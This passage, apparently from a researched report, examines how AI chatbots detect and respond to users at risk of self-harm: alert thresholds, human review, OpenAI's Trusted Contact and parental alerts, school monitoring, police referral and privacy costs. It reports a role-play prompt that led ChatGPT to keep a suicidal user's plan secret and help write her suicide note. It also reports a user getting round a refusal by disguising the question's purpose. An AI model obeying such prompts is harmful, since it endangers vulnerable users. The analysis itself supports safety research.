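The threshold should therefore rise with each banner. If the first banner does 1,000 times as much good for someone in danger as it does harm to someone like Daniel, it is worth showing at a probability of 0.1%. If the twentieth that week does a tenth as much good and five times as much harm, the ratio falls to 20 and the threshold rises to almost 5%. After the first few, a different response would probably be better than another banner. Companies could study this by counting how often users open a helpline link, dismiss it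 or leave the conversation.

Refusing to give information can protect someone by withholding a dangerous detail, but it can also obstruct a nurse, a worried parent or a patient asking about the side effects of a new medicine. In August 2025, OpenAI described training GPT-5 to give a partial or general answer in such cases instead of refusing outright. A false alarm then does less harm, because the patient still learns something useful.

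Ending the conversation is a much harsher response. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, if Google's Gemini classifies self-harm as highly likely, it stops the conversation and redirects the user to crisis resources. They argue that cutting someone off in a crisis may do harm. If so, ending the conversation raises C and lowers B, and both changes raise the threshold. A refusal can also fail to protect the person. The writer Django Ellenhorn has described getting around a refusal while suicidal by disguising the reason for a question.

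### The reviewers' time

Human reviewers can dismiss false alarms before anyone outside the company hears of them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems may miss a user's intent. A reviewer who finds Daniel's outline for chapter one can close his case in a minute. Even then, Daniel loses some privacy, because a stranger has read his drafts.

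A false alarm also takes reviewers' time away from other users. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users signed up for a service that alerts a friend, a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% would flag about 28,000 of these 12 million people a week, about 12,000 of them falsely. Spending 15 minutes on each flag would take about 180 full-time reviewers. OpenAI may need fewer if it sends reviewers only the more serious cases, or more if the people who sign up are at higher risk than average.

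Those 28,000 flags amount to about 168 an hour. If the team can review 170 an hour and the company lowers its threshold so that flags rise by 10%, the backlog will grow by about 15 cases an hour. Within half a day, each new case will wait more than an hour. Every false alarm in the queue then delays help for somebody else. Reviewers could take the most urgent cases first, but that depends on how well the program grades severity, which is one of its weaker points.

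Many false alarms can also make people less careful, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Seyedsalehi and Fazel acknowledge this as a risk of using prediction models for rare outcomes. A reviewer who has dismissed 50 alarms in a row about novelists and students may dismiss the next one too quickly. If the monitor catches 90% of true cases and tired reviewers forward only 80% of those, the whole system catches 72%, but tests of the monitor alone would still show 90%.

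### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI began offering Trusted Contact in ChatGPT in May 2026. OpenAI describes the process as follows:

1. An adult user chooses one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can ask someone else.
3. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
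4. Trained reviewers examine the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app notification, without chat details or transcripts. It gives the general reason, asks the contact to check in and links to advice on difficult conversations.

The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* help page warns that the feature is not an emergency service. It couldn't easily be one, because an hour is a long time for someone in immediate danger.

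A false alarm does fairly little harm under this design, because the user has agreed to the scheme and chosen who will hear about it, and a person has checked the case. If Daniel's sister gets a message by mistake, she will probably ring him, and he will explain about the novel.

But the warning in step 3 comes before the human review, so Daniel learns that his sister might hear about his chats even if the reviewers later dismiss the alarm. He might then stop using ChatGPT for the book, or remove her as his contact, which would leave him without the protection if he became suicidal next year. Someone in real danger could use the warning to ask for help in their own words, but they could also remove the contact. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain whether that would stop an alert already under review.

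Leaving the transcript out of an alert protects the user's privacy, but it also means the contact can't tell whether the alert concerns a page of fiction or a plan to self-harm tonight. Alarm fatigue can affect families as well as reviewers. After three mistaken alerts, Daniel's sister may wait until the weekend to ring him.

OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on errors. To judge the scheme, outsiders would need to know how many people have signed up, how many the automated system flags, and what share of those the reviewers dismiss. They would also need to know how often a contact checks in and finds no danger, how often the review takes longer than an hour, and how many enrolled users harmed themselves without any alert. OpenAI can count sign-ups, flags and dismissals from its own records. It could learn something about false alarms by asking contacts and users a short question a few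 days after each alert.

It is also a little unclear what the alerts are meant to detect. The announcement refers to users who may have discussed harming themselves, while the help page refers to suicide. Someone who injures themselves with no wish to die might fit only the first description, so a researcher could count an alert about them as either correct or false.

### Alerts to parents

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can also get alerts, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Trained reviewers check these cases too, and parents can't read the conversations. OpenAI accepts in *Introducing parental controls* that it will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and argues that this is better than staying silent. It is assuming that C in the formula is small compared with B.

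Alerting a parent is reasonable for many families. A parent in the next room can sit with a child, arrange a doctor's appointment or make the home safer, which a friend in another city can't do. But a teenager doesn't choose their parents the way an adult chooses a trusted contact. If trouble at home is causing the distress, an alert might do harm even when it is correct, and a mistaken one could expose something the teenager had good reason to keep private.

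Missed alerts may be as big a problem as false ones. In BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, a tester describes posing as a teenager who intended self-harm and receiving no alerts on the linked parent account, even several weeks later. ChatGPT also assured the tester that nobody would contact a parent. BrightCanary sells software for monitoring children's devices, so it benefits when ChatGPT's alerts look unreliable. A staged test also can't show whether the classifier missed the messages, the reviewers dismissed them or the notification failed to arrive.

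Still, the result fits the earlier report that the alerts had failed, and it points to a risk that accuracy figures leave out. A parent who expects an alert may watch less closely, so a system that sends none could leave some children less safe than having no system. In February 2026, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement" with parental controls, but engagement doesn't measure how many alerts were right.

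### What happened when schools monitored students

School monitoring is the closest large-scale precedent for sending such alerts. Thousands of American districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scan what students write on school accounts and devices, then notify school staff and sometimes the police. The companies disclose little about their false-alarm rates, so most of the useful figures come from public records.

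In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. The Associated Press obtained the data, and Lurye reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. In one case, staff called photography students to the principal's office because the program had detected nudity in their pictures. Students who had kept copies could show that the program was wrong.

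If a third of the alerts were useful, that would be a higher PPV than a chatbot monitor could expect in most of the earlier examples. But the figure covers every kind of alert, including those for nudity and violence, and no clinician checked the officials' decisions, so an alert that staff took seriously wasn't necessarily about a student in danger. The data also can't show how many at-risk students the program missed.

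In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation under a state law called the Baker Act, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in serious danger, but the public figures don't cover what happened to them afterwards. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says that a very high number of children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

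School officials in Lawrence credit the program with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle has told districts that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. The digital-rights group EFF objects that Gaggle itself designed the measure behind this number.

There is good reason to doubt that Gaggle saved 5,790 lives. In McHugh and colleagues' review, about 0.3% of people outside psychiatric care who had expressed suicidal thoughts later died by suicide. At that rate, Gaggle would have had to identify about 1.9 million suicidal students and prevent every death among them. The students behind its most serious alerts were probably at much higher risk, but even at ten times the rate, Gaggle would have had to identify about 193,000 students correctly and prevent every death among them.

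A better study would compare similar schools that start monitoring at different times and count hospital-treated self-harm in both groups. It would also count arrests, involuntary examinations and students who stop confiding in anyone. These counts would measure what happens to students, while the number of alerts measures only how active the program is.

### Calling the police

Chatbot companies mostly don't contact the police when the danger is to the user. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. When it introduced parental controls a month later, it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services about a teenager, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

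By April 2026, OpenAI was notifying the police of imminent and credible threats to other people. Its listed responses to self-harm were crisis resources, encouragement to seek help, alerts to parents and the planned Trusted Contact feature. The company did not restate the August policy or announce a decision about teenagers. Saltz and Leibowicz, who reviewed the leading companies early in 2026, knew of none that reported self-harm cases to the police.

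Crisis lines sometimes send the emergency services when they judge that a caller is in imminent danger, which is known as active rescue. This can save someone who is alone and unable to ask for help. But people with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that it is often fraught, especially for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Saltz and Leibowicz give no figures for how often visits help or injure people, so the threshold for a police visit can't be worked out with any confidence. The threshold probably also differs between people. If a needless visit does half as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold is 33%, but it might be twice that for someone with more to fear from the police.

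The possibility of a police visit can do harm even if none takes place. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people hide suicidal thoughts to avoid active rescue. If a chatbot company started calling the police, some users would stop telling the chatbot about their plans, so it couldn't give them even a careful reply.

### When doctors disagree about hospital

A police visit can lead to an involuntary hospital stay, and the best recent evidence on whether that helps is discouraging. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied 16,630 first-time evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A relative or neighbour there who is worried about someone can call a public hotline. If the official who answers approves the request, the police take the person to an emergency department, where a doctor decides whether to hold them for up to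 five days.

Emanuel and colleagues relied on the fact that patients saw whichever doctor was free, and that some doctors were much more inclined to hold patients than others. Comparing patients who were and weren't held would be misleading, because doctors try to hold the people in most danger.

Suppose one doctor would hold 90 of every 100 similar patients and another would hold 70. Any difference in their patients' later outcomes should come from the 20 patients the doctors would treat differently. If the stricter doctor's patients have 0.2 more deaths per 100, those extra deaths fall among these 20, which is a rate of one extra death for every 100 people held only because they saw the stricter doctor. The method works if both doctors see similar patients and affect outcomes only by deciding whether to hold them. Emanuel and colleagues therefore compared doctors working at the same hospital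 at similar times.

Being held raised these borderline patients' chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%, and raised their chance of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. It also reduced employment and earnings, and led more people who hadn't used a homeless shelter in the past year to use one. The researchers found no sign that it much changed whether people got continuing care or took their medication.

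These results are preliminary and come from one county with a high rate of involuntary hospitalisation. The deaths include accidental overdoses, and some of the patients had come to the hospital as a danger to others. The results also don't apply to patients whom every doctor would have held, who might benefit a great deal. But if the results are right, B is negative for the borderline group, so a more accurate flag would not make holding those patients worthwhile.

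Alerts to families can also lead to involuntary hospital stays, because friends and family made nearly half of the referrals in the study. Officials in Allegheny County approved 84% of calls to its hotline, and doctors held 78% of the people they evaluated. At those rates, if 5% of people who receive a Trusted Contact message called a similar hotline, about 3% of the messages would end in an involuntary stay. Doctors would presumably release more of the people flagged by mistake, although 46 of the 424 doctors in the study held everyone they evaluated. A mistaken message to a relative therefore carries a small chance of a hospital hold, which is much more harmful than the message itself.

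### The cost of missing someone

Sophie Rottenberg's case shows the harm that can follow when someone at risk is missed. The 29-year-old told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from everyone close to her. She used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple* reports that the prompt told Harry not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private.

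In RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, recounts that her daughter told the chatbot, Harry, that she had a loving family and good friends but was going to take her own life after Thanksgiving. Harry made some suggestions that she seek help, according to RTÉ, but alerted nobody. It also helped her with her suicide note. Her family learned of the conversations about six months after her death, when her best friend looked through her laptop.

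Unlike Maya, Rottenberg stated her intention and gave a time, so a message-level classifier could have detected it. Even under a fairly high threshold, her messages would have justified several responses, including refusing to help with the note, asking more questions and messaging a friend she had chosen. The Allegheny County evidence is a weak argument against doing more in a case like hers, because doctors might well have agreed about the danger she was in.

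Trusted Contact didn't exist when she died. It might have helped if she had signed up before the crisis, but someone who tells a chatbot to keep everything private may never name a contact. False alarms do less harm when a scheme depends on consent, but such a scheme will also miss some of the people most determined to hide.

Reiley wants chatbots to alert the authorities when a user states a plan for self-harm, whether or not the user agrees. That could reach people whom an optional scheme misses, as long as they still tell the chatbot. But Reiley also thinks the promise of secrecy encouraged her daughter to share dark thoughts. Suppose a careful reply alone helps 4 in 100 people who disclose a plan, and adding a compulsory alert raises this to 5. The alerts would do more harm than good if over 20% of those people stopped disclosing. If adding the alert raised the number helped to 10 instead,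 it would be worthwhile unless more than 60% stopped. A company could get a first estimate of how many would stop by asking users, before any crisis, what they would still tell a chatbot that might call someone.

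## What monitoring takes from privacy

A user may have no objection to a chatbot that shows a helpline number but would stop confiding in one that might call someone. Calling someone takes far more of the user's privacy than showing a number, although people describe both as surveillance.

### Five intrusions

Suppose Maya writes one evening that she doesn't want to be alive. The company that runs the chatbot could then do any of the following:

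1. Read the message, meaning that a program checks it for signs of risk.
2. Infer her mental state, for example that she is having active suicidal thoughts.
3. Keep that inference after the conversation ends.
4. Let staff see it, usually along with her messages.
5. Tell someone outside the company, such as her sister or the police.

| Intrusion | Message-level classifier | Conversation-level monitor | Cross-conversation monitoring |
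|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | One at a time | The conversation so far | Several conversations |
| Inferring a mental state | Not necessarily, since it can score the text alone | Usually | Usually |
| Keeping the inference | Not needed | Not needed after the conversation | Needed, unless the company keeps the old chats instead |
| Letting staff see | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Telling someone outside | Optional | Optional | Optional |

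Only cross-conversation monitoring requires the company to keep a record after a conversation ends. The company chooses separately how to respond to signs of risk, and no design requires it to use a human reviewer or message Maya's sister. A classifier that checks one message at a time could therefore lead to a police visit, while a company with months of notes could use them only to make its chatbot's replies more careful.

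Automated reading adds the least to the loss of privacy, because the chatbot already has to process each message to answer it, but it affects the most people. In the earlier example of a million users, a monitor with 99% specificity reads everyone's messages and flags 11,335 people, and the company could keep those flags. If a second automated check, whose errors are independent of the first's, screens the flags, reviewers see the chats of about 1,700 people, including about 500 who showed no explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

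### A chat history is sensitive without a risk label

Companies that store chats already hold much of what a risk monitor would look for. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analysed chat histories that users donated. Among conversations in which people disclosed a lot about themselves, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts.

Even one conversation can reveal many personal facts. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 240 people, based on profiles from a US health survey, in chats about their troubles. They told the model to treat personal information as private. Another model read each transcript and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and history of counselling. It found evidence for about nine facts per conversation, and its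 first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive facts about mental health, and 45% exposed all six.

These conversations were synthetic, and real ones would reveal different things. Transcripts of real counselling sessions contained evidence for about the same number of facts, but the person's level of depression came up in 27% of the transcripts, compared with 86% of the synthetic chats. The person's sex came up in 86% of the real transcripts and 25% of the synthetic chats. The experiment therefore probably overstates how often a chat reveals someone's mental health and understates how often it contains clues to their identity.

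Even if a language model can learn this much from the text, a risk label makes the information much easier to use, because anyone who gets hold of a list of scores can sort it in seconds. A label can also mislead, because a high score next to Daniel's name doesn't show that he was writing a novel, which someone who read all of his chats would probably realise.

### Whom users worry about

For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Thirteen named the unwanted sharing of chat logs with employers, insurers or other outsiders as a main concern. One feared that her problems would count against her in job applications, and another feared that she might be refused a loan. Only five focused on hacking. Seven wrongly assumed that the US health privacy law HIPAA,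 which binds doctors and therapists, also covered their chats.

People with diagnosed conditions seemed less concerned in a British study. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people with conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. The interviewers planned to cover privacy, among other topics, but participants had little to say about it. They were more interested in getting help at two in the morning without feeling judged. Several still left out identifying details, and some wanted to choose what the chatbot remembered.

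Both studies interviewed only people who were already using chatbots for support, so neither can show how many others stayed away because of privacy worries.

### The chilling argument

Monitoring may also change what people are willing to say, which critics call a chilling effect. As an argument against monitoring for self-harm risk, it has four premises:

1. Users learn that the company monitors their chats.
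2. Some of them then disclose less.
3. Those who hold back include people at risk.
4. The harm done by their silence is greater than the good done by the monitoring.

Many users know little about what happens to their chats. In the American interviews, Kwesi and colleagues found that 17 of the 21 participants had only vague ideas about how companies stored or used their data, and 13 never read privacy policies. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) reports that most of the 1,944 American adults surveyed didn't know that most services train on conversations by default.

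A company can't count on users staying unaware of monitoring. ChatGPT warns users before it notifies a Trusted Contact, and the Raine family's lawsuit has publicised the number of times OpenAI's software allegedly flagged their son. If monitoring works only while users are unaware of it, one widely read news story could make it ineffective.

#### Do people say less?

The clearest tests come from questionnaires. For *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015), 789 members of the US National Guard answered two sets of questions about current suicidal thoughts. They knew that their answers to one set could lead to a referral to military mental health staff, who would not see their answers to the other. When a referral was possible, 6.0% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 9.4% when it wasn't.

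Fear of a referral probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Of the soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts when it could have consequences, 39% denied them on the confidential measure, the opposite of what fear would produce. Some answers must have changed for other reasons, and the researchers didn't vary the order of the two measures. Still, a trial with young people also suggests that people are less likely to report suicidal thoughts when doing so could have consequences. *Using The Case-Study Methodology to Teach Ethics to Public Health Students* describes how the trial's staff changed the consent form to say they would break confidentiality if a participant reported suicidal thoughts. The number of participants who reported such thoughts then fell significantly.

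Chatbot users don't always act on their worries about privacy. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people, of whom ten withheld, disguised or otherwise protected personal details and eleven took no precautions. Seven of these eleven saw possible harm but gave priority to immediate relief.

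One woman in her sixties or seventies protected her privacy by asking the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. She would look like Daniel to a monitor. If monitoring leads more people to do this, real distress will become harder to tell from fiction, and the monitor will become less accurate even if nobody stops writing to the chatbot.

To measure the effect of its alerts directly, OpenAI could offer a new alert feature to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, then compare how often people in each group mention suicidal thoughts. The comparison would have to include everyone offered the feature, because people who sign up may differ from those who don't.

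#### Do people at risk hold back?

The evidence suggests that people in danger also go quiet when monitored, which makes their silence harder for a company to accept. In *Mental health screening amongst police officers* (Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues, 2021), 90 Australian officers answered the same questions twice, once for their employer and once for independent researchers. The officers told their employer about only 76.3% of the symptoms they reported to the researchers. Officers with the fewest symptoms disclosed 84% of them, compared with 70% for those with the most.

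These were symptoms of distress and trauma, not suicidal thoughts. The difference by severity may be partly a statistical effect. If the team sorted officers by their answers to the researchers, the highest scorers would include some who answered on an unusually bad day and would have scored lower on any other survey. A police employer also has more power over an officer's career than a chatbot company has over most users.

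More direct evidence comes from interviews with 26 people who attempted suicide within 60 days of denying suicidal thoughts at a clinic visit. According to NEJM Journal Watch, some said they had feared the clinician would overreact, for example by immediately suggesting hospital. Others attempted suicide under the influence of alcohol or drugs that had brought on new suicidal thoughts. A promise of confidentiality might have helped the first group disclose their suicidal thoughts, but the second group may not have had any at the time of the visit.

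Young people also worry about who will find out. Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* summarises a survey of 513 young people who had all had suicidal thoughts and been in therapy. 39% had never told their clinician about the thoughts, most commonly because they feared it wouldn't stay confidential. People who had previously attempted suicide were more likely to have disclosed, so those who hadn't disclosed may have been at lower risk on average, though not at low risk. In *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, adolescents worried most about how their parents would react, and not knowing what a doctor had to tell parents was a reason to hide suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire.

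#### Is the loss greater than the gain?

Monitoring chatbot conversations can take a lot of privacy from users because people tell chatbots things they keep from other people. In a survey reported by Insurance Journal (2026), 51% of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for a psychologist. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from someone close to them, a colleague, a doctor or a therapist. DuckDuckGo sells itself on privacy, so it has an interest in the result.

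If the possibility of an alert reduced disclosure as much as the possibility of a referral did in the National Guard, from 9.4 to 6.0 per 100 people, 36% fewer people would disclose suicidal thoughts. To make up for this, each remaining disclosure would have to lead to effective help about 57% more often than without alerts. A better automatic reply is very unlikely to reduce disclosure this much, but a compulsory call to the police might.

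The two measures in the National Guard also show that the fear comes from answers being passed on. The soldiers knew that researchers read their answers to both, but only one set of answers could reach military mental health staff. The police officers were likewise more open with researchers who promised not to pass on their answers. The argument that monitoring makes people less open is therefore strongest against telling someone outside the conversation and much weaker against a program that reads a message and changes the chatbot's reply.

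The loss of privacy remains even when monitoring leads only to a reply from the chatbot, because users may not believe that the matter ends there. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional or social support in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*. One wrote that being too honest about your struggles could lead to "the police showing up at your house". Chatbot companies mostly don't call the police about self-harm, but a user who thinks they do may still keep quiet.

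### A check that users choose

Many people might welcome monitoring if they could choose it. Purohit and Heuer's participants opposed a ban on using chatbots for mental health, but wanted clear ways for a chatbot to pass serious cases to a person. One woman thought it would help if ChatGPT told her therapist what she was really thinking, because the therapist would know sooner how she felt. A man suggested that a care provider could recommend the chatbot and review the conversations, which would involve all five intrusions.

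Nine of the 21 Americans wanted chatbots to recognise when a conversation turned to mental health and then offer more privacy, for example by asking whether to save the chat. A company could do this with the same classifier it uses for monitoring, and let the user decide what happens next.

Samaritans Radar shows what can go wrong when someone else decides whether a person is monitored. The British charity Samaritans launched this free Twitter app in October 2014. Anyone could sign up to have it scan the tweets of every account they followed. If it found a phrase such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to", it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet. The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this, and the app didn't tell them when it sent an alert.

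Samaritans hoped its Radar app would help friends notice cries for help on Twitter that they might otherwise have missed. Critics pointed out that a stalker or an abusive former partner could sign up just as easily and learn when someone was most vulnerable. Some people with mental health problems said they would tweet less openly. People could opt out, but only if they had heard of the app. The charity suspended Radar after nine days and later closed it permanently.

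People objected to the app because it inferred their mental state from their tweets and reported it to somebody they hadn't chosen, even though the tweets were already public. The same objection would apply to a chatbot company that picked a relative from a user's contacts to alert. OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids this objection because the user whose chats are monitored chooses who may be alerted.

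Leaving the choice to users also has a drawback. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone in crisis may find Trusted Contact hard to set up. A company could offer the feature to all users when they sign up, while most of them are well, but people who don't expect to need it may skip it.

### What else can happen to the record

A company that keeps a record for safety may later use it for other purposes. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) compares how the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek may use conversations for training, human review and advertising, or pass them to other companies.

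Mental health services have already reused data in ways that surprised their users. Crisis Text Line shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a for-profit spin-off that made customer-service software. Crisis Text Line stopped sharing them in 2022, within days of a critical report in Politico. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had shared users' details, including that some had been in therapy before, with Facebook and other companies for advertising.

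A company could be even more tempted to reuse an estimate of someone's mental state. A program that detects lonely people who chat until four in the morning also identifies some of the chatbot's heaviest users. The company could use that information to suggest a break, or to work out which messages keep those users online.

Records can also leak. A hacker stole the therapy records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and in 2020 demanded money from individual patients in return for not publishing their records. ChatGPT had a much smaller leak in March 2023, when a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and a title alone can reveal a suicidal crisis.

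Courts can also demand records. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The order covered new chats until late September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

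Conversations can still contain identifying details after names are removed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model inferred from one synthetic conversation that the user was a 43-year-old woman with anxiety and depression who worked as a medical practitioner, lived with her child and had recently had counselling. A colleague could probably recognise a real user from these details.

### Reducing the cost

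A company can limit each of these risks, but every measure also limits what monitoring can do.

#### Keeping less, for fewer purposes

The simplest protection is to delete notes and scores soon. Hackers can't steal deleted records and courts can't demand them, although a court can order a company to stop deleting. But the monitor can then no longer detect warning signs spread over a longer period. A company that wants to keep notes for years should first show that the old ones make its monitor more accurate.

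A purpose limit lets a company use a record only for a stated aim. OpenAI promises to use safety summaries only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and not for general personalisation. Under such a rule, the company gives up advertising revenue and possibly some useful research, but it can easily loosen the rule later. In the same announcement, OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where the aim would be to stop users from harming others. A user who accepted notes meant to protect her might object to being treated as a suspect. Storing the notes where advertising and other teams can't reach them would protect users better than a promise, especially if outside auditors could check.

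#### Letting users see and correct notes

If users could read and add to their safety summaries, Daniel could note in his that he is writing a novel, which would protect his privacy and make the monitor more accurate. *Disclose with Care* (2026) describes a similar interview chatbot, which points out sensitive information in a person's answers after the interview and lets them edit it, with AI help if they want. Sehgal and colleagues suggest optional summaries of recurring themes in a user's chats, which could show the user a pattern without reporting it to anyone else.

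If users can read and correct the notes kept about them, a person who wants to hide a plan could change an accurate note. Reading "you may be suicidal" could also upset someone who is alone at night, and a partner who picks up the phone could see it. A dated note of what the user said avoids some of these problems because it contains no judgment about risk. The company could keep the original note beside any correction, but then the user wouldn't really control the record.

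#### Processing on the device

The program that looks for risk could run on the user's own phone and store its results there. The company would then not see the risk assessment unless the user agreed to send an alert. It would still receive the user's messages, because its servers need them to generate replies, unless the chatbot also ran on the phone.

Detection doesn't have to involve another company. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed donated companion chats with openly available models they ran themselves, because the chats were too sensitive to send to an outside provider. For 12 of 14 signs of emotional overreliance, at least one of their setups worked satisfactorily. But some of the models were far too large for a phone, and the team first removed by hand any transcripts that consisted only of role-play. A phone would need a smaller model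 that could handle Daniel's chats without human help. Notes on a phone are also lost when the user changes devices, and the company can't easily check what the program misses.

Users don't seem to value this protection much either. In the 2026 survey, Kwesi and colleagues asked how nine privacy controls would affect people's willingness to use a chatbot for emotional support. The odds of a higher willingness rating were 60% lower for switching off memory, and 75% lower for processing on the device, than for a button that deletes conversations. The comparison was with deletion, not with having no control, so these results don't mean that the two controls put people off. Many participants didn't understand what processing on the device meant. One thought it would let them continue a chat on another device, and others worried that the chatbot would be less clever.

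#### Encryption

Encrypting a stored history with a key that only the user holds would make it useless to a thief and mostly useless to a court. But a computer still has to process the readable text while the chatbot writes a reply. A company can do this inside protected hardware that its own staff can't look into, and can run a risk classifier there too.

If nobody at the company can read Daniel's chats, nobody there can review an alarm and dismiss it if it is false before his sister gets a message. The user could agree to unlock the relevant part for a reviewer, but someone who is frightened or ashamed may refuse. Researchers would also need volunteers to share their chats to find out how many cases the classifier misses.

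#### Counting without identifying

A company that only wants to know how common suicidal thoughts are doesn't need to know who has them. Suppose a program on each user's device checks for signs of suicidal planning once and then tosses a virtual coin. On heads, it reports the true answer. On tails, it tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. If p is the true share of users with signs, the share of "yes" reports is:

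share of "yes" = 0.25 + 0.5p

The company can solve this for p but learns very little about any one person. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone with signs (75%) as from someone without (25%), so at a base rate of 0.15%, a "yes" raises the probability that the person has signs to only about 0.45%.

The random answers make the estimate less precise. With a million users, the margin of error is about 0.17 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. With 100 million users, it is about 0.017 points, which is small enough to detect a large rise after a new model is released. The program's false alarms would still distort the result. The company would also have to limit repeat reports, because a year of fresh weekly answers from each user would reveal the truth about most of them.

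These statistics could show that a chatbot is making people worse, as could tracking the chatbot's own behaviour. But they can't help Maya tonight, because the method is designed to hide which user needs help.

### When someone in crisis asks to delete the note

Suppose Maya tells the chatbot on 3 March that she has thought about suicide, and the chatbot saves a note. Two weeks later, she is doing worse. She finds out about the note and tells the chatbot to delete it.

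When a user asks the company to delete its note about her self-harm risk, some designs leave it no decision to make. If the company collects only population statistics, there is no note. If the note is on her phone, or encrypted with a key that only she holds, she can destroy it herself. A purpose limit doesn't settle whether to delete the note, because the company would be keeping it for the purpose it promised. Short retention only means that the note will be deleted later. The difficult case is a readable note on the company's servers, which she may want to delete because she is ashamed of it, or because she has decided to harm herself and doesn't want anyone to interfere.

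The request doesn't show which of these is true, because Daniel would make the same request if the note were mistaken. One participant in the survey by Kwesi and colleagues described people in abusive relationships who need to find support and then delete everything before their partner searches the device. A delay could be dangerous for them.

The company should probably delete the note straight away. The current conversation is better evidence of Maya's state than a two-week-old note, and the chatbot can still ask her directly whether she is in danger and offer help. Refusing would confirm her fear that she has lost control of what she says, and she might stop talking. The company also shouldn't create a new note saying that she asked for the deletion, since that would defeat the purpose of deleting the first.

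If reviewers are already deciding whether to alert her Trusted Contact, there is a case for keeping the material until they finish, which should take about an hour. The chatbot would have to tell her about the delay, and she should have been told about this exception when she signed up. The company could also ask her in advance, while she is well, whether a future deletion request should take effect immediately or after two days, with immediate deletion as the default. She might choose the delay if she knows how her crises usually go, but almost certainly not if she lives with a violent partner.

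Deleting conversations immediately could still lead to a death. If Maya comes back the next morning and asks only for help finding a home for her dog, the chatbot will have no record of the earlier conversation and so no reason to ask how she is.

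## What the law requires and what it restricts

The law also affects whether a company can delete Maya's note and whether it should have written one. A law could impose three duties that are easy to confuse. A duty to respond means reacting to what a user says, for example by showing a helpline number. A duty to look across conversations means connecting what a user says today with what they said last week. A duty to tell someone means alerting a relative, a doctor or the police. The companion-chatbot laws that California and New York passed in 2025 impose only the duty to respond.

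### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots". These are AI systems that give adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, as well as some video-game characters and smart speakers. The law probably covers ChatGPT, which many people use for company as well as work.

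An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation or self-harm.

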